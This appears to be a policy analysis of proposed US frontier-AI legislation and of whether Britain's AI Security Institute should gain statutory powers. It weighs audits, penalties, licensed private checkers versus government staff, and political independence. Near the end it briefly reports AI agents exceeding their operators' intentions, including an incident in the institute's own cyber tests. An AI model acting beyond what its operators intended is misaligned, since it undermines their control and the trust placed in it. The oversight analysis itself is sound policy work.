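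Under the FRONTIER Act, the public could wait a long time to see the annual audit. If the auditor delivered the report on 31 January, the company would have until 2 March to publish it, a year and a day after the release. The auditor must describe "material" departures from the framework and say whether the company "substantially complied". Missing a biological weapons test before release looks material, but finishing an evaluation three days late, as Anthropic did in 2024, might not be.

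A court could fine the company at most $1 million if the breach ended when the company released the model, or $40 million if it lasted until the company ran the test. Neither text settles which applies. Even $40 million is only 0.8% of $5 billion, the minimum revenue a very large developer could have had over three years. A court order requiring the company to comply might worry it more than the fine. An emergency order would be unlikely, because a missing test alone does not show that catastrophe is imminent.

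Under the June draft, the public might never learn which company was responsible, because CAISI's reports would combine findings from different audits and the audits themselves would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The company's name would probably become public only if an attorney general sued. The FRONTIER Act is much better on this point, but it lets developers redact material to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", and a developer might argue that a safety test is one of these. The developer would have to describe and justify the redaction, and the under secretary could compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

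### Two proposals without a government compliance check

Other proposals would have CAISI focus on models. In *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026), Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law suggested that developers voluntarily submit models with materially new capabilities to CAISI for testing two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious hacking risk, it would tell the cybersecurity agency CISA, which could use an existing fund to help likely victims prepare.

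Ball and Frazier preferred a voluntary scheme partly because they doubted that the president could impose a mandatory one. The strongest candidate for a legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry towards national defence. Its information-gathering powers mainly serve to find weak points in supply chains, so using them to force a company to hand over a model would stretch their purpose. Ball and Frazier thought that developers would cooperate anyway, because none would want to explain after a wave of cyberattacks why it had avoided a federal test.

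This could work quickly and without new legislation. The June executive order soon adopted a voluntary approach too. But CAISI would learn only what a model can do. In the example above, it would have no reason to ask whether the company had run its own biological test. The company could also decline to take part.

OpenAI went further in June with *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI repeated in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the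 testing of the most advanced systems.

The blueprint would separately require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. CAISI would certify other private assessors to look at technical questions, including progress towards AI that speeds up its own development, powerful models in internal use, and security. Those assessors would report to CAISI, but the blueprint does not say who would receive the compliance audit. In the example, CAISI's own evaluation might cover biological weapons and so partly make up for the missing test, but the auditor, rather than CAISI, would discover that the company had skipped it.

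The deadline rule is the weakest part of the plan. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. OpenAI is reasonably concerned that an understaffed agency could hold up releases indefinitely. Khan suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension when it misses the deadline, which would address that concern without releasing the model automatically.

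### Government staff or licensed private checkers

Both House texts rely on private organizations to examine the companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis of the June draft, describes independent verification as a middle ground between self-assessment and direct government review. Illinois lawmakers also chose third-party audits, but without a licensing system. Virginia has ordered a study of such a system.

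Khan questions whether the government needs private checkers. Federal programmes usually license private checkers when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. Only about five companies develop the most advanced models, so government staff could plausibly do the work and might be ready sooner than a private checking industry that barely exists.

A rough calculation supports this, though its inputs are invented. Suppose each check takes 12 people three months, or three person-years. Checking five companies twice a year would then take 30 person-years and cost $12 million, at $400,000 per person-year including overheads. That is more than CAISI's 2026 budget of about $10 million, but only 12% of the $100 million a year that the June draft authorises through fiscal year 2029. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, though the draft also lets CAISI collect fees from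 developers and checkers. The FRONTIER Act authorises no specific sum, and its only developer fee would cover the cost of a company register.

Finding qualified people would be harder than paying for the work. Khan thinks that with $100 million in funding, CAISI would be constrained mainly by competition with industry for scarce experts, along with the cost of classified computing. The June draft would let the commerce secretary set technical staff's pay outside the normal scales, up to the vice president's salary, but leading AI companies can pay far more. Under a licensing system, private checkers could offer higher salaries and pass the cost on to developers, but they would be recruiting from the same small group of experts.

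Compliance work may also need fewer of these experts than model testing does. Someone has to understand what a biological weapons test involves, but an experienced auditor can check whether the test took place before the release date. The shortage of experts would be a problem when judging whether the safeguards would stop a capable attacker, which is much more technical.

Another reason to use government staff is that they can draw on classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, and Khan notes that assessments inside government could stay close to it. This information matters for judging whether safeguards are adequate, but much less for checking approvals, deadlines and test records, which a private auditor could examine without a security clearance. A government team with clearances could handle the few questions that depend on classified information.

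The most obvious objection to private checkers is that the developer pays them. In both texts, the developer also chooses them. The conflict of interest would be worse than in ordinary auditing because a firm that lost one of five possible clients would lose a fifth of the market. Rules against financial ties and payment by results would help, but a checker could still hope to be hired again. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as the standard remedies, but the House texts require neither, although the licensing rules could add them. If CAISI assigned a checker to each developer and collected the fee itself, the developer would have much less influence.

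The threat of losing a licence may also keep checkers honest. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary must revoke a checker's licence after finding that models it verified lacked acceptable protection, unless the checker shows that it reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This exception gives checkers a good reason to report problems, but an official might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three checkers had one. Both texts also protect licensed checkers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which encourages firms to enter the market but removes another reason to be careful.

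Government staff have conflicts of interest too. CAISI would need people who have worked at the leading developers, and some would expect to go back. Khan recommends recusal rules and waiting periods before officials can return to industry. These precautions are common and would probably be easier to enforce on public employees than on the staff of several private firms.

The best argument against leaving the work to CAISI alone is that it is exposed to political pressure, as the administration's pause on its public reports shows. An inspector in that position might go easy on a favoured company or look too hard at one in dispute with the president. The commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director under the June draft and the under secretary under the FRONTIER Act, neither for a fixed term.

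Private checkers would still face some of this pressure, since they would depend on the same officials for their licences. The June draft gives CAISI a particularly broad power to revoke a licence on any finding that the checker cannot verify acceptable protection. The FRONTIER Act dropped that ground for revocation.

Both texts make it harder for officials in Washington to suppress a finding, because state attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports and could sue even if the federal government chose not to. But a state case has to wait while the US attorney general pursues the same violation, and a federal lawyer friendly to the developer could settle for very little. Only the FRONTIER Act requires developers to publish the reports, with redactions. Publication would probably do more to protect the findings from political interference than using private checkers would.

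Direct government checking looks practical with so few developers, and it would stop companies from choosing their own examiners. But after how CAISI was treated in 2026, it would be risky unless the findings had to be published and also sent to a second recipient outside the administration. Khan considers a hybrid reasonable because the number of models and internal uses may grow. Government staff could check the main promises each year and assign the work they can't handle to private firms.

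### Where the bills stand after the elections

The June draft was never a formal bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

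The FRONTIER Act would also indefinitely limit state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its framework duty would begin a year after enactment, but the limits on states have no such delay. Khan warned that OpenAI's blueprint could leave a period with neither state rules nor a working federal system, and the same could happen under this bill. The bill restricts state laws that impose "new" obligations, so courts might have to decide whether it also restricts laws already in force.

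The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no further action as of early September. The bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September, and the Hugging Face breach led him to seek new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 16 September, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, 2026) announced an appeal to House leaders. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported the next day that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

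Frontier's *After the 2026 Election, AI Enters the Age of Operating Accountability* (2026) noted that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, while the presidency stayed Republican. If the FRONTIER Act has not become law by the time the new Congress begins in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They could then restore the whistleblower protections and decide whether CAISI has a part in the system. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto.

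## Whether the UK institute should have statutory powers

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models two years before the American bills appeared, but its government has not introduced comparable legislation. UK AISI still tests models only with the developers' consent. MPs have repeatedly asked whether the institute should have a "statutory footing", which could mean several very different powers.

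### From a promise of binding rules to four principles

In May 2024, according to wired-gov, the Commons science committee proposed that the next government publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release. The committee also wanted ministers to be ready to legislate if existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. Labour went further in its manifesto for that July's election, promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

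The government has since given several reasons for not acting on the promise. When asked in Parliament in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). A financial regulator, for example, would oversee a bank's use of AI. This approach is a poor fit for the risks UK AISI studies, because a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous whichever industry uses it.

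Kanishka Narayan took over the AI brief that September. When asked in October about making pre-release tests mandatory, he said the institute had tested more than 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers (Parallel Parliament). In January 2026, a speaker in a House of Lords debate complained that the government had "stalled" on its promise (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

On 25 February, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether he planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute's access to unreleased models was unparalleled and that he had "seen no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform". He promised to keep the question under review. At the same hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti contrasted AI with medicines, which need approval before sale, but Narayan thought AI was much more like the internet.

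He had softened a little by 8 July, when he told MPs he was "not at all ruling out" that a statute might at some point be an improvement. After the summer's incidents with AI agents, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Senior officials appeared before Byrne's committee the next day and, by his account, admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

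Andy Burnham, who became prime minister over the summer, made the latest statement on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. He set out four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. On verification, he wanted independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", to be able to check whether developers were managing risks effectively. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

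That is close to a compliance role, but Burnham did not propose a legal duty to admit the experts. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), offers companies UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. It commits the government to passing a cybersecurity bill that would require organisations such as hospitals and energy suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but mentions no bill on frontier AI developers. Burnham hopes to reach an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

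### The minister's case for keeping access voluntary

Narayan gave his fullest defence of the current system at the July hearing, whose transcript is the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers give Britain unreleased models because the state has built a capable team of testers.
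2. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States gets such access through a statute.
3. The leading developers are foreign, which limits what Britain can make them do.
4. Anyone who wants to replace a system that works should therefore show that the replacement would not lose the access.

Narayan's argument depends on a real risk that developers would withdraw if Britain legislated, though he did not predict that they would.

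The claim about capability has good support. Developers shared their models without any legal duty to do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting technical talent despite paying less than private companies. Developers get expert testing that they might struggle to buy elsewhere.

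Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, objected that Britain was nevertheless "entirely dependent" on American goodwill. Events soon supported him when the White House asked developers in September to hold back new models from UK AISI. Access was restored 17 days later, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The skill of the institute's testers presumably hadn't changed in that time. It gives companies a reason to share models, but it cannot protect the institute's access when a company's own government objects.

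A British statute might have helped a little. The White House had made only a request, and a legal duty to supply UK AISI would have given a company a respectable reason to decline it. But the company might also have faced conflicting demands from the two governments, and the US government has far more power over it. A British law would have been almost useless against an order like the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

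Researchers at Oxford raised the same concern about dependence that week but proposed a different remedy. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes their proposal for Britain to develop advanced AI with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, on the model of CERN or Airbus. The researchers estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Such a consortium would give Britain a stake in a frontier model, but it would not give UK AISI any right to test American models.

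Narayan's claim about other countries was weaker evidence than it sounded, because the lack of examples in July was mostly due to hardly anyone having tried. The EU's power to demand models took effect on 2 August, 25 days after he spoke. There is no public sign that the EU has used it to obtain an unreleased model, so he may still be right about results.

Narayan was right that the developers are mostly foreign, but British law can reach them to some extent. He had told the human rights committee in February that many of the people who work on Google's Gemini models are at DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London. Parliament could also set conditions for selling a model in Britain, wherever it was trained. A company that disliked the conditions could launch late in Britain or not at all, but it seems unlikely to give up British customers to avoid handing over a model it already hands over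 voluntarily.

The leading companies may also be less hostile to regulation than the argument assumes. Burnham reported that some people in the AI laboratories had told the government that intervention was needed, and OpenAI has proposed a US law that would require testing by CAISI. But companies can more easily accept a legal duty to their own government than to several foreign governments, each with its own timetable.

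The more likely loss from statutory powers is in the quality of access. UK AISI has received versions of models that rarely refuse requests, access to the models' visible reasoning, and frequent meetings with engineers. Parliament would find it hard to specify all of this in law, and a company under compulsion might supply only what the law required. This is a good reason to be careful about compelling access to models, but a much weaker reason not to require access to company records, because companies provide few of those voluntarily.

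Maynard also pointed out that Britain could not stop a release. Narayan agreed, but said Britain could not stop increasingly capable Chinese models either, so it had to prepare for dangerous AI as well as try to contain it. A British veto would therefore offer incomplete protection. But his argument does not count against a right to test models or inspect records, since better information would help with the preparations he wants.

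### Four meanings of "statutory footing"

A statute could give the institute a legal identity, a right to access models before release, a right to see company records, or a duty to report on whether developers follow their frameworks. Parliament could enact any of these without the others.

The public petition *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (May 2025) called for the institute to have legal authority to evaluate models before their deployment in the British market, and for teams from the institute to work inside existing regulators. It had 15 signatures when Parallel Parliament (2025) recorded it.

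Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to match a new government department, made a much weightier proposal on 18 November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and recommends ways to close each. The gaps include having no statutory powers for model access, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wants controls on how companies use models internally, mandatory incident reporting and better protection for whistleblowers.

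| Power | What would change | Who has proposed it in Britain | Would it make the institute a compliance checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Parliament would define the institute's purpose and structure | The 2025 petition | No |
| Right to models before release | A developer could not lawfully refuse to supply a model | The 2025 petition; Byrne's committee, as a gap to close | No |
| Right to company records | Inspectors could see test logs, approvals and incident files | Byrne's committee comes close, with independent verification of safety claims; Burnham's embedded experts might see some records, but he proposed no legal right | Yes, for officials |
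| Duty to report on framework adherence | Parliament and the public would learn whether developers had kept their promises | No prominent proposal | Yes, if the institute also had the records |

A legal identity would mainly protect the institute from ministers. The government changed the institute's name and emphasis in February 2025 without needing Parliament's approval. Kyle (2025) wrote to the science committee's chair about the change in *Letter AI Security Institute*, ten days after announcing it at a conference in Munich. The government could also shrink the institute or give it other work in the same way. An act of Parliament would make such changes slower and more public, but it would not by itself give the institute access to any models.

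A legal right to access models would need careful drafting. eWeek notes that a testing requirement would have to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also the agent built on it, with its tools, login credentials and network access. The law would also have to address problems UK AISI has already had, such as too little time to test and final safeguards delivered in a broken configuration. Otherwise, a developer could supply an early checkpoint two days before launch and claim to have complied.

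Even a well-drafted right of this kind would only make today's tests more dependable, because it would not give the institute access to the company's records. If the institute could see those records but had no duty to report what it found, officials might be the only people who learned of a breach. With a duty to report but no access to records, it would have to rely largely on what developers chose to tell it.

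The UK's Climate Change Committee, which Parliament set up by statute in 2008, reports every year on the government's progress towards its emissions targets. Ministers have to respond, but the committee cannot enforce the targets. A similar body for AI could publish a yearly report on how well each developer follows its safety framework, without any power to fine developers or delay releases. Developers might react by making their frameworks vaguer, so the law would probably have to set some minimum content too.

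Other British proposals would give new powers to bodies besides the institute. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain. The committee's report concentrates on equality, privacy and access to redress, so a regulator based on it might pay little attention to safety frameworks. In June, a speaker in the Lords asked for principles such as transparency and accountability to be put on "a statutory footing" (Parallel Parliament (2026)), but the phrase referred to rules for businesses that use AI, not to the institute.

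### Partner or inspector

UK AISI's best work on safeguards has depended on developers showing its staff the weaknesses in their systems, as OpenAI did in regular meetings in 2025. If the same staff could report the company for a breach, its lawyers would probably want to attend those meetings, and engineers might stop volunteering problems.

Advising developers also conflicts with judging their compliance. If the institute finds a flaw in a filter, advises on the repair and tests the result, it may later have to report whether safeguards it helped improve met the developer's framework. A critical report might embarrass the institute as well as the company.

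British regulators have handled this conflict in different ways. The Health and Safety Executive both advises employers and prosecutes them. In aviation, one body investigates accidents without assigning blame and another regulates airlines, partly so that pilots and engineers will talk freely to the investigators. The aviation arrangement seems to suit AI better, because the institute needs a handful of companies to speak candidly and has few other ways to learn what they know.

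Narayan's own historical comparison supports giving somebody enforcement powers. In his October speech, he recalled that early laws protecting children in mills achieved little until 1833, when the government created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. He rightly concluded that laws need expert institutions behind them. But Parliament had also given the inspectors the right to enter the mills, and they would have been much less useful if they had needed the owners' permission.

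The institute has experts but no powers, which is nearly the reverse of the problem before 1833. A report described by MLex, a regulatory news service, found that UK AISI had world-class technical capacity but was "disconnected from regulatory action". Narayan told the human rights committee that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. But Ofcom enforces online safety law and has no general duty to check AI developers' safety frameworks.

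Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute's role to move further from inspection. It would help set the requirements for private testing firms, and Britain's national accreditation service would then certify the firms. It would also act as an "honest broker" in international research. They warn against overstretching its technical staff, which is another reason to give compliance work to someone else, since that work needs fewer such experts.

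The most workable division would probably leave testing with UK AISI and make a separate inspectorate responsible for records and adherence reports. The inspectorate could ask the institute for technical advice and use its published findings. The institute could still have a legal right to access models, since companies have less to fear from talking frankly to a body that can demand their models than to one that can also open their files. The two bodies would need a clear rule about what they could share, because separating them would achieve very little if the institute passed everything engineers told it to the inspectorate.

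### Who oversees the institute

New powers would make the institute's own accountability more important, and its recent record with Parliament is mixed. In July 2026, Byrne's committee asked to meet UK AISI as part of its inquiry into AI and the workforce. The institute did not confirm the request until September, when it proposed a date during the parliamentary recess for the party conferences. In a letter of 7 September to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne called the request central to the inquiry and wrote, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He asked for a reply by 15 September.

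The institute appeared before the committee on 13 October, about three months after the first request. The delay may have been innocent, since the institute was dealing with the incident in its own cyber tests in late July. But that incident also gave MPs more reason to want a prompt meeting.

An institute that tests AI models can itself be a source of risk. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, listed UK AISI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported agents exceeding their operators' intentions. UK AISI deserves credit for investigating its own tests and publishing the results. But it would not accept a developer's investigation of itself as independent verification, and Parliament should probably hold the institute to the same standard.

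MPs have limited means of checking the institute's work. The institute is a unit of government, and by convention civil servants who appear before a committee speak for their minister. The minister has refused to list the models the institute is testing, which leaves a committee with little to check. Even the institute's place in government is hard to follow. By September, Narayan held posts in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November, the institute's web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described the institute as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

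The institute has moved closer to ministers. Jade Leung, its former chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September and also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham quoted the directors' letter at length when he set out his four principles. This access gives the institute's warnings more influence, but it could also make it awkward to publish a finding that contradicted the government's account of a developer or a partnership.

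A statute could deal with some of this by requiring an annual report to Parliament, fixed terms for the directors and an outside investigation of serious incidents during tests. It could also let a few MPs see the confidential list of models tested, with dates and the access each developer gave. Parliament has a precedent in the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members see secret material about the intelligence agencies and publish what they safely can. Ministers could show Byrne's committee the list in private now, without waiting for a statute.
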